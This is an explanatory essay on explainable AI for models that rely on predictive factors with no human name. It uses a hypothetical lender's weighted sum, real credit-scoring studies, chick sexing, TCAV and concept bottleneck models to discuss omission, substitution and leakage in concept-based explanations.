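# Explaining AI models whose predictive factors have no human name

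## Predictive factors and the methods that explain them

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a record of something (a face, a heart trace, a list of purchases) and estimates an outcome that nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient will fall ill or a borrower will repay. People once wrote the rules of such programs by hand. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rules from past cases with known outcomes, and it uses whatever properties of the record help, including ones nobody had thought of. Explainable AI is the field that builds methods for describing what a model relies on. These methods mostly use terms that people already have, and it is much less clear what they can offer when a model relies on something that has no name.

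A hypothetical lender makes small loans through a phone app, which logs 340 quantities while an applicant fills in the form, such as how long each screen stays open, how often the applicant goes back, and the pause before typing the amount. The lender trains a model on 100,000 old loans, and it ranks new applicants rather well. An analyst finds that nearly all of the ranking comes from one weighted sum of the 340 numbers. The sum starts with 0.021 times the seconds spent on the terms screen, minus 0.013 times the number of corrections to the address, and continues for several hundred terms, none of which matters much alone. She checks the obvious interpretations and finds that the sum doesn't measure haste, since many slow applicants score high, or age, or having a cheap phone. She also can't find anything shared by the fifty applicants with the highest values, so nobody can say what the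 sum measures, although the lender can compute it for anyone in a millisecond.

Each of the 340 logged quantities is an input variable. The weighted sum is a predictive factor, meaning a property of the input that the model uses and that helps it predict the outcome. It is also an unnamed factor, because people had no ready word for it when the model found it. However, "no name" can mean several things.

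Lenders already work with data of this kind. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2018), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases at a German online furniture shop that ships before collecting payment. They predicted non-payment from ten traces, few enough to name, that customers leave just by registering, such as the type of device, the hour of the purchase and a typing error in the email address. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, computed about 5,500 indicators from the phone records of 7,068 subscribers of a South American telecom to predict who would fail to pay a phone bill.

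### Representations, directions and held-out data

In the invented case, the factor is a visible sum over the inputs. Larger models are harder to read because they don't predict from the inputs directly. A neural network passes the inputs through a series of layers, each of which represents the applicant only as a new list of numbers. That list is the model's internal representation of the applicant, also called an embedding, especially when it is used for another task. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe such a network at the financial company Revolut. They trained it on 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades and movements through the app. It condenses a customer's history into a list of 192, 512 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the size of the model. Training sets these numbers, and nobody assigns them a meaning.

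A direction in a representation is a set of weights, one for each number in the list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives every applicant a single score. For example, the list (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and the direction (1, 0, 2) give a score of 0.2 + 0 + 1.0 = 1.2. Any direction is therefore a candidate factor, as Dell and Rambachan (2026) explain in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, a lecture for economists. They warn that a typical direction combines several concepts. A direction becomes a predictive factor only if the model uses it and it improves the predictions. Ostroukhov and colleagues test their representation partly by freezing it and fitting a simple linear formula to its numbers, for instance to predict default within twelve months. The weights of that formula are a direction, so the Revolut researchers are in roughly the same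 position as the invented lender, with default risk expressed as a weighted sum of several hundred unnamed numbers.

With that many weights to adjust, a training algorithm will always find some combination that fits the old loans, including patterns that arose by chance. Modellers therefore train on part of the data and judge the result only on the rest, called the test set. Dell and Rambachan describe this as a firewall, meaning that how someone found a factor doesn't affect the test as long as the search never used the test set. The analyst can therefore check whether her sum predicts default without knowing what it represents.

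AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's success. In predicting loan defaults, it is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two defaulters score 0.8 and 0.3 and three repayers score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

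R² suits outcomes that are amounts. It is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, calculated as one minus the sum of the model's squared errors divided by the sum of squared errors from always guessing the average. If three borrowers end up owing 200, 400 and 600 euros and the model predicted 300, 400 and 500, its squared errors add up to 20,000. Guessing 400 each time gives 80,000, so R² is 0.75.

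Figures from real data are usually lower. Berg and colleagues got an AUC of 0.683 from a credit bureau's score alone, 0.696 from their ten traces alone and 0.736 from both together. For customers whom the bureau could not score, the traces reached 0.722 on the data used to set the weights and 0.688 on other data. That gap gives an idea of how much of a result can be luck, even with ten variables. Björkegren and Grissen had 5,500 indicators but, at a default rate of 11%, fewer than 800 defaulters. Their standard models scored 0.71 and 0.76 on held-out subscribers from the same months, but 0.63 and 0.60 when trained on an earlier group and tested on a later one. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, which used shorter phone histories and only one later period. But Björkegren and Grissen also think that such models pick up temporary shocks, and a version that compared only people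 from the same week held steady, at 0.62 and 0.64. An unnamed factor that predicts default among held-out people from the same period may therefore fail to predict it in a later one.

Learned representations seem to capture information that named variables miss in some cases but not others. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports a 1.25% gain in AUC on credit default from a network that reads transaction records, three times the gain from a typical new model in that business. Ostroukhov and colleagues report an AUC 12.4% above that of Revolut's earlier credit model after further tuning, but the company does not disclose the starting figure (from 0.70, that would be a rise to 0.79). *EventGPT* (2026) reports that adding its model's representation of bank customers' histories to a table of hand-built features left the AUC unchanged or lowered it.

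Dell and Rambachan give an example in which replacing a model's features with plain-word descriptions lowered R². They predicted how much inflation people expect, partly from explanations those people wrote. Ten background characteristics gave an R² of 0.108 on held-out responses. Adding twenty features taken from a representation of the texts raised it to 0.167, and replacing those features with twenty descriptions in plain words lowered it to 0.147. The test set had only 589 responses, so the exact gap deserves little weight.

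### Four kinds of explanation

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) sorts the methods for explaining a trained model into families, four of which are enough for most purposes. Each of the four answers a different question about the model.

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input mattered to a prediction. Some change one input at a time and record how far the prediction moves, while others average an input's contribution over every possible subset of the other inputs. A weighted sum needs no such method, because each input contributes its weight times the amount by which the applicant differs from the average. These contributions add up exactly to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. The analyst can list them for any applicant, but the 340 entries, though correct, don't help her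 understand the prediction.

A concept-based method tests whether a known concept, chosen in advance by the analyst, mattered to the model. To test hurry, for example, the analyst collects applicants who were in a hurry and others who were not, finds the direction in the model's representation that separates the two groups, and checks whether the risk score rises along it. The resulting explanation is in words from the start, but it can only cover concepts the analyst chose to test.

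Example-based methods are meant to show what the factor looks like. Yeh and colleagues use the term for methods that trace a prediction back to particular training cases, but exemplars are more useful for an unnamed factor. These are inputs that a researcher picks because they display the factor strongly, and then shows to people. When the exemplars are faces or heart traces, people may notice something in them. The analyst's fifty printouts were also exemplars, but she noticed nothing, possibly because people are not very good at spotting patterns in columns of timings.

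A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the output. For example, the applicant would have got the loan if she had spent forty more seconds on the terms screen. The lender's sum has far too many such explanations, because moving almost any of the 340 quantities far enough would change the decision, and so would countless combinations of small changes. The method is more interesting with images, because a researcher can alter a face until the score changes and show people both versions, called a morphed pair.

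*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) compares most methods in the field to the simple, approximate models that scientists build of physical systems too complicated to understand in full. Some of these methods approximate the AI model only around a single decision, so their explanations hold only for that decision.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The analyst wants to know why the model gave this applicant a high risk score, and why people who tap through the form in this way fail to repay. These questions are easy to confuse. She can answer the first completely with arithmetic, but she can only guess at the second. A broker may be filling in the form for clients whom the banks have turned down. Or the app may have run slowly during three bad months for the local economy, in which case the factor reflects the state of the server. The model's weights would be the same in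 both cases, so she can't use them to tell which explanation is right.

Some published R² values measure how well named features reproduce a model's internal representation, and others measure how well they predict the outcome. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues, 2026) reports the first kind, using readable features of bank customers' histories, such as the number of payments in the last thirty days, to reproduce a model's representation of those customers. Some components of that representation stay "purely latent", with no readable counterpart. The R² values for inflation expectations are of the second kind. A set of names could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so it matters which one a figure reports.

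*Learning from learning machines* (2021) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining what it models, for science in general, and *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) treats accuracy as necessary but insufficient for an explanation to reflect the thing under study. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes the strongest claim, that even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't establish how nature produces the outcome. A model is reliable when its predictions match what happens, and an explanation is faithful when it correctly describes what the model computes. Scientists often take a reliable model, explain it faithfully and read the result as a finding about nature. But they check reliability by comparing outputs with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model,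 so they never examine how the outcome comes about. Suppose two models are right on every possible input, but only one follows the same steps as nature. Both are perfectly reliable and both have a faithful explanation, yet the explanations disagree. A scientist who has only one of the models can't tell whether its steps match nature's.

One concrete case is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Explanation maps correctly showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right side of the image. When researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predictions shifted much more than when they swapped randomly chosen patches of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half of their performance. Testing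 at new hospitals will reveal a coincidence of this kind, but not one that holds everywhere. The way patients lie or stand for the image may be an example of the second kind, since it had the same relation to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. To detect such a coincidence, researchers have to deliberately obtain images in which the relation is absent, for example from a ward that positions every patient identically.

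For many purposes, tracking the outcome is arguably enough. Oh and Jin grant this for prediction, and a lender that only wants to price loans may be satisfied with it for as long as the pattern lasts. Another possible objection is that causal assumptions can be built into the model, so that it has to share the structure of what it predicts. Oh and Jin reply that the structure then came from whoever built it in. That seems right, and their argument shows that accuracy and a faithful explanation together guarantee nothing about causes. Explanations can still suggest useful hypotheses, provided that someone can check them against outside knowledge or with a further experiment.

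Outside knowledge is much easier to apply when a factor has a name. Berg and colleagues found that the difference in default rates between iPhone and Android customers is as large as the difference between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. They explained this using a separate study rather than their own model. In that study, Bertrand and Kamenica had found that owning an Apple device is among the best predictors of an income in the top quarter. Björkegren and Grissen computed only indicators with some intuitive link to repayment, partly because they expected such links to last and partly because partner firms can be wary of black boxes. The invented lender's analyst can't consult any research on what correlates with her weighted sum, because no one else has ever computed it.

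## What it means for a factor to have no name

The lender's analyst may be unable to name her weighted sum for several reasons. It might measure something she would recognise once someone pointed it out, or something no person could notice in a log of timings. It might also measure something that can't be described in fewer than 340 terms. An explanation can help much more in some of these cases than in others, so a test for each would be useful.

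### Five cases

In the mildest case, the language has no single word for the factor, but a sentence or two describes it well. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, which English speakers have to paraphrase as warmth and cosiness in company. A researcher can test whether only a word is missing by giving a written description to people who have never seen the factor and checking whether they can then sort new inputs much as the model does.

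Sometimes people can see a difference but can't say what it is. Bird-watchers often recognise a species from a glimpse too brief to make out any single feature. They call what they recognise the bird's "jizz" (Horsey, 2002, *The art of chicken sexing*), but they can't list the features that make it up. Jizz therefore has a name but no description, unlike *gezelligheid*, which English speakers can describe but have no word for. To test whether people can see a difference they can't describe, they are first given labelled examples to study and then asked to sort new ones. If they sort them correctly, they can see the difference. They then write instructions for newcomers. If the newcomers do no better with the instructions than without them, people still can't put the difference into words.

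Other differences are too small or too fast for people to perceive, but instruments can measure them. Heart traces usually run at 25 millimetres of paper per second. If a model relied on an interval that lasts two milliseconds longer in some patients, the difference on paper would be a twentieth of a millimetre, which a cardiologist could not learn to see even with practice. A difference is of this kind if people can't learn to sort the raw traces by eye, even with repeated feedback, but can sort them easily with a measurement. Once someone has found the right measurement, they can usually describe the difference ("this interval is longer"), even if there is no single word for it.

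Anyone can compute the lender's sum, but it seems to have no short description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. On its account, someone who understands a set of observations can reproduce them, or predict new ones, from an explanation shorter than the observations themselves. Being short isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. The analyst can test her sum by looking for a shorter formula, or a description in words, that gives nearly the same scores to held-out applicants. Thirty of the terms might be enough. She has to decide how closely the scores must match, because a factor may have a short description at one level of precision and none at a stricter one. If she finds no short description, one may still exist, because no general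 method can prove that a description is the shortest possible.

Finally, a model might use an untranslatable concept, one that people could not grasp even with effort and good teaching. The only test is to try to teach it, and only success is conclusive, because a better method might still work after a failure. A confirmed example is therefore hard to imagine. *Position* (Ayonrinde, 2025) proposes two teaching methods that use a model's own representations to give people new concepts. A possible candidate for an untranslatable concept is the idea behind the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match victory over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The move surprised experts, and Hewitt and colleagues write that people have yet to understand the general idea behind it, but that only shows that nobody has explained it so far.

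Secrecy is a different problem from namelessness. A lender that refuses to reveal its formula may be hiding something as ordinary as income and missed payments, which an outsider with full access to the model would understand immediately. The analyst studying a nameless factor already has full access and still can't tell what the factor represents.

An unnamed factor is harder to distinguish from a large number of named ones. A hospital's model might add up 200 known risks, such as smoking and high blood pressure. Explaining it fully would take a long time, but every part could be put into words. The lender's model also adds up named quantities, so the analyst should check whether they share a single unnamed factor. She could divide the 340 quantities at random into two halves and calculate each half's share of the sum. If applicants who score high on one half also tend to score high on the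 other, both halves probably reflect a common factor that has no name yet. It may turn out to be something ordinary, such as a slow connection that delays every screen. If the two scores are unrelated, the model more likely combines several hundred small effects, with nothing further to name.

### What chick sexers could not say

Chick sexing is a popular example of a skill that people have but can't explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks early, but they used to have to wait five or six weeks for the adult feathers to appear. In the 1920s, Japanese specialists found that they could tell the sex of a day-old chick from the "bead", a pinhead-sized bump inside its rear opening. Professionals look at each bead for about half a second and sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. According to Horsey, they say they often have no idea how they decide. One recalled a chick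 about which "there was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that professionals could partly describe how they told the sexes apart. They knew they were looking at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But they said they matched each chick to a "type", and their estimates of the number of types ranged from 45 for each sex to over a thousand. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram of what to look for.

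Biederman had spent almost two decades, on and off, trying to find the difference in a published set of pictures. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the part of each picture that mattered. There they saw that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch, he agreed. Like an attribution method, his circles showed only where to look. The researchers still had to compare males with females at that spot to put the difference into words.

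They tested the rule on 36 students and academics with no experience of chick sexing, who sorted 18 pictures, half of them showing males. One group then spent about a minute reading instructions that said where to look and compared the male bead to a ball or a watermelon. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%, while the uninstructed group's fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals got 72% on the same pictures. The instructed novices also began to make the professionals' mistakes. The picture-by-picture correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. This suggests, more strongly than the accuracy alone, that the rule captures much of what the professionals respond to, even if they had never put it that way.

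The novices' lead over the professionals means little. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types, and with a live chick a professional can press on the bead and watch its shape change. All five professionals misjudged one picture in which the angle made a hollow bead look rounded. A more serious weakness is that Biederman and Shiffrar tested their rule on the same 18 pictures they had derived it from, so novices might do worse on new ones. Biederman and Shiffrar also think that professionals need to match types for the rare chicks on which the rule fails. Still, novices learned a large part of the skill from a minute's reading, so most of what the experts had seemed unable to put into words could be described briefly.

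Horsey suspects that this is true of such skills in general, and that people who seem to recognise a whole are using separate cues without noticing. His best evidence comes from reading. In experiments by Van Orden, people deciding whether a word named a flower often accepted "rows" (for "rose"), which suggests that they had turned the letters into sounds on the way to the meaning, even though most people feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. He also describes a wading bird that drew a crowd of bird-watchers because its jizz was unfamiliar, but which turned out, when it came close, to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

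These cues were all fairly easy to learn once someone had found them, but the cues a model finds may often be harder to learn. People can recognize a bulge from almost any angle, and Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people are good at this sort of contrast. But people are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature, and they find it extremely hard to learn rules that require several features at once. Nothing in a training algorithm favors the differences that people find easy. If a model sorted chicks by a slight change in curvature combined with two other measurements, novices might learn very little even if an expert circled the right place.

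### Human and machine concepts

A common picture shows two overlapping circles. Been Kim, now at Google DeepMind, used it in 2022, the year of her talk *Beyond interpretability* at the machine-learning conference ICLR. One circle, H, holds the concepts that people have, and the other, M, holds those that a machine has. They share the concepts in the overlap, and the rest of M holds machine concepts that people lack. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) treats the rest of M as knowledge that people might acquire. The researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero, and four grandmasters improved after studying positions that illustrated them.

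Hewitt and colleagues doubt that a model's factors fully match human concepts even where the two seem to overlap. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked how positive or negative a text was, and called it the "sentiment neuron". It matched human judgements reasonably well, but Hewitt and colleagues expect it to differ from them in systematic ways that are easy to miss because the name is familiar.

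The set of human concepts, H, also changes over time. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By that standard, *smartphone* was not a human concept a hundred years ago. The difference between the two kinds of bead was a doubtful case while experts could use it but not explain it, and it clearly became a human concept once a page of instructions could convey it. So a machine concept may fall outside H only because nobody has needed it or worked it out yet.

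Freiesleben guesses that, for prediction alone, there are many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. One of his examples is a network that tells sweaters from shoes by the texture typical of sweaters, where people would use shape. But anyone can see and describe a knitted texture from close up. His guess about which concepts people use may well be right, but the number they couldn't learn might still be very small.

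Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these "alien concepts". They define them as machine concepts that people lack and that are "effectively untranslatable" into human terms. They add that such concepts affect the model's computation and are fundamentally incomprehensible to people. But people can comprehend some concepts that they can't translate. Nobody can translate a bird's jizz into a list of features, yet people learn to recognise it from examples. Here, a concept counts as untranslatable only if people can't comprehend it at all.

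Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general-purpose AI systems built on neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. A system could have thousands of alien concepts and still fit the conjecture, as long as they made little difference to what it does. The conjecture matters most to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network through the steps of its internal computation, which could hardly proceed if most of those steps were beyond human understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state the idea as a claim about human understanding, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. Its weak form is that they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some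 "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define.

They acknowledge that they offer no argument for the principle, but they do draw an analogy with computers. Any computer with enough memory can in theory run any other's programs. Perhaps some minds are universal in a similar way and can understand whatever another mind of the same class understands. But running a program doesn't require understanding it. Anyone could compute the lender's sum for an applicant by hand and still know no more than the analyst does. Interpretability research needs some version of the principle to hold, but that isn't evidence that it does.

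### Whether existing words are enough

Hewitt and colleagues don't go as far as untranslatable concepts, but they do argue that people can't understand AI with the words they already have. Their argument is roughly this:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts are missing from human thought and others only resemble human ones.
2. To understand or control a machine, people must be able to refer to its concepts and convey their own to it.
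3. Existing words stand for human concepts, and anyone who uses one for a machine concept will tend to assume that the two match.
4. A long description can avoid that mistake, but it is too cumbersome to use again and again, and it doesn't combine easily with other words.
5. People therefore need neologisms, new words for machine concepts and for the human concepts that they want machines to learn.

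The difference in concepts is a starting assumption. Cases like AlphaGo's move illustrate it but aren't meant to prove it. The premise about communication fits language models best, because people control them with words. The lender's model takes no instructions, so a new word for its main factor would only help people talk to each other about it, though that can still be useful. Chess players developed terms such as "fork" and "pin" over many games and discussions, and conversations about positions would take much longer without them.

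An obvious objection is that people can describe at length any concept they have no word for. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that speakers of a language without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and would find it hard to form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title. If a long description is always possible, existing vocabulary is sufficient, though inconvenient.

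However, they may have conceded too much. The objection clearly works when only a word is missing. It also works for the lender's sum, but only because the full formula counts as a description, and the analyst had that formula from the start. Chick sexing suggests that when people can see a difference but can't say what it is, a description often exists, though it doesn't suggest that one always does. For an untranslatable concept, the model's weights might provide a complete description that is of no use to anyone.

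A new word wouldn't solve these harder cases either. Naming her sum would bring the analyst no closer to knowing what it measures. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it, so they want new words to stand for concepts just within reach. They take this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who studied what learners can do with help but not yet alone.

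### Whether larger models will converge on human concepts

New words might be unnecessary if the gap closes by itself. Hewitt and colleagues describe this view as an extrapolation. Within a few years, language models went from barely producing a coherent paragraph to writing poetry and computer code, so the shared region seems to have grown, and with more data and larger models it might eventually cover everything.

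Some evidence suggests that machines arrive at human concepts without anyone teaching them. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. A study by McGrath and colleagues, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, compared the program's internal states with human chess concepts on positions from about 100,000 human games. During training, AlphaZero first picked up the value of the pieces and then, in a short burst, basic knowledge of openings. Freiesleben adds evidence from image recognition, where engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task. This wouldn't work if the network had learned only quirks of its original data. The reuse shows that the concepts are general, but not that people share them. Tests for concepts that researchers choose come closer to showing that, and one found that a network relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines.

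But such tests miss whatever lies outside the overlap. They also concern concepts that already have names. A model that relies on many named concepts may need fewer unnamed factors, but the tests do not show which of the five cases the remaining factors belong to.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap won't close. They point out that tiny changes to an input, or one meaningless word in a prompt, can drastically alter a model's output for reasons that people can't follow. But neither example shows that the reason is beyond human understanding. People can measure a change even when it is too small to see, and they can see the stray word but can't explain why it matters.

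They also argue that machines which outperform people will probably widen the gap, because such machines can do things people don't yet know how to do. This doesn't quite follow, since a machine can do better using the same concepts people use. A pocket calculator uses ordinary arithmetic and still beats everyone at multiplication, and a chess program can win by examining more positions. AlphaZero is stronger evidence, because it had concepts that were new even to grandmasters. But the grandmasters' improvement suggests that those concepts were teachable. The example therefore supports a gap between what machines and people currently know, but counts against calling these particular concepts untranslatable.

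Sakhno and colleagues found components without a readable counterpart in 2026, which also points to a gap. But they had a limited stock of features, and finding a gap in one model doesn't show whether the gap shrinks as models grow. A direct test would be to train the same kind of model at several sizes and measure how much of each one's representation people could reproduce from concepts they already have. Agreement among large models would not be enough, since they could all converge on a factor that no person recognises.

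Training rewards a model for predicting well, so it pushes the model towards human concepts only where those concepts predict well. If an interval two milliseconds longer helps to identify patients at risk, a better model of heart traces is more likely to use it, even though no cardiologist could see the difference on paper.

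## What explanations built on familiar concepts leave out

Explanations built on familiar concepts use terms that someone has to choose in advance, so they have no obvious way to include a factor without a name. Some concept-based methods test a finished model for concepts that an analyst supplies, while others build a model that can predict only from such concepts. For example, a cardiologist could get an explanation in terms of heart rate or the height of a wave even if a model of heart traces relied on an interval too short for anyone to see.

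### Testing a model for a chosen concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. Suppose a network recognises zebras and an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to it. She proceeds as follows:

1. She collects pictures of striped things (30 pictures per concept were enough in one of the original tests) and a set of random pictures.
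2. She runs both sets through the network and records its internal representation of each picture at one layer.
3. She fits a linear separator, a flat boundary that puts the striped pictures on one side and the random ones on the other. The direction at right angles to this boundary, towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra picture, she works out whether the network's zebra score would rise if the representation moved a tiny step in that direction.
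5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which it would rise.

The fourth step needs only the gradient, which lists how fast the zebra score rises with each number in the representation. If the gradient for one picture is (2, −1) and the stripe direction is (0.6, 0.8), the result is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. Because this is positive, the picture counts towards the score.

Even a random set of pictures produces some direction. The analyst therefore repeats the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and drops the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of a network that Kim and colleagues studied, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

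TCAV can work well when the right concept is among those tested. Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures with captions, some of which were wrong, then removed the captions to see which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. When fifty people were shown attribution maps instead, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed.

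A list of words can't include a factor that has no name. TCAV needs only examples of a concept, so the lender's analyst could give it the fifty applicants with the highest sums. The result would only confirm what she already knew, that whatever these applicants share raises the predicted risk.

A high score is also weak evidence of how much a concept matters, because TCAV counts only whether the output rises, not by how much. The lender's model is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same for every applicant, and every concept must score either 0 or 1. Even a concept that overlapped only slightly with the sum could score 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could also use the size of the effect, which would help here.

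### Building a model out of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model predicts an outcome in two steps (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, *Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). The first part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. Developers need training cases in which people have labelled both the concepts and the outcome. They can convert an ordinary network by shrinking one of its layers to one number per concept and penalising wrong concept predictions during training.

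Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Their best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.418 on a scale of arthritis severity from 0 to 3, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, the best bottleneck model misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Users can also correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers replaced two of the ten X-ray concepts with the correct values, the error fell to about 0.3.

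Explaining the predictions in familiar terms reduced accuracy little or not at all, but both tasks had unusually complete lists of concepts. Radiologists use those ten concepts to assign the severity grade. For the birds, the researchers used a majority vote to give every member of a species the same attributes, so a bird's attributes almost identify its species. There is no comparable list of reasons why people fail to repay loans.

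### Omission and substitution

An explanation can leave out a factor that matters to the prediction. When a TCAV explanation does this, the model still uses the factor, but the analyst doesn't learn about it. A strict bottleneck model can't use the missing factor, so its predictions get worse, which someone may notice.

Adding concepts to cover what an explanation leaves out can make it less useful. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in studies with human participants that explanations become much less useful beyond about 32 concepts, although existing methods used hundreds or even thousands. They also found that explanations depend heavily on the probe dataset, the labelled collection researchers use to test the model for concepts. Many concepts were also harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain.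 For example, a network that recognises bedrooms easily but lamps only with difficulty probably does not recognise bedrooms by their lamps.

In newer systems, other AI models supply the concept labels, so long lists of concepts are now easy to produce. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes that these systems still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and concludes that their lists leave out information in the inputs. Some of the gap in accuracy may come from mistakes in applying the concepts. But the systems can also use only concepts that someone can specify in words, so even a very long list can't include an unnamed factor.

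Substitution happens when the nearest familiar concept gets the credit for a factor that isn't on the list. Suppose the lender's model uses only its unnamed factor. It gives a 30% risk of default to the 50 applicants with a high value of the factor and 10% to the 50 with a low value. It doesn't use hurry at all, but applicants with a high value happen to be in a hurry more often:

| | Hurried | Not hurried |
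|---|---|---|
| High value of the factor | 40 applicants, 30% risk | 10 applicants, 30% risk |
| Low value of the factor | 10 applicants, 10% risk | 40 applicants, 10% risk |
| Average predicted risk | 26% | 14% |

The factor raises an applicant's predicted risk by 20 points and has a correlation of 0.6 with hurry. Hurried applicants therefore get a predicted risk 12 points higher (0.6 × 20), entirely because of that correlation. An analyst whose list of concepts includes hurry but not the factor sees this difference and wrongly concludes that the model penalises hurry.

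She can find the mistake by comparing applicants with the same value of the factor. Among those with a high value, the model gives 30% whether or not they were in a hurry. She can do this check without naming the factor, but she has to isolate it first, and an analyst who already has a plausible explanation may see no reason to look for such a factor.

Even a concept that someone defines by examples can stand for something else. Kim and colleagues made a direction for "CEO" from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits and ties. If a model were sensitive to this direction, an analyst might report that it responds to status when it responds only to clothing. Analysts can check for this with little effort by sorting other pictures along the direction.

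### Leakage

A bottleneck model isn't necessarily safe from these two problems, even though it predicts the outcome only from named concepts, because a concept's score can carry information that doesn't belong to that concept. This is called leakage. It can happen because the first part of the model usually passes on numerical scores rather than yes-or-no answers. For example, a lender's model could give hurried applicants a hurry score of 0.97 if they had the unnamed factor and 0.91 if they didn't. Anyone reading the scores would take both to mean "hurried", but the second part of the model could use the difference to separate the two groups.

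Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily a concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer to both was "no" for every remaining image, so the correct answers could not help tell odd digits from even ones. But a second network could do this from the first network's two scores with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The first network was never trained to tell odd from even. Its scores reflected how closely each image resembled a four or a five, which preserved a good deal of information about the image's shape.

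In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left an important concept off the list. They generated data with three unrelated yes-or-no concepts, in which the outcome was "yes" if at least two of the concepts were. Someone who knows only two of the answers can be certain of the outcome when they agree and has to guess when they differ, which gives an AUC of 0.875. A bottleneck model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. It had encoded the third concept in its scores for the other two, each of which predicted the third with an AUC of about 0.75.

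Leakage can also lead to substitution. In the same experiments, one of the named concepts appeared more important than it was, although the three were unrelated in the data. In the example of hurry, the familiar concept was credited with the factor's effect because the two were correlated, but here the training process created the connection.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) also found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used datasets whose concepts carried no information about the outcome. A model that passed on numerical scores for these concepts was still highly accurate. When the researchers turned the scores into definite answers, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Using definite answers may not always solve the problem, because Mahinpei and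 colleagues had already found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about an image than one would expect.

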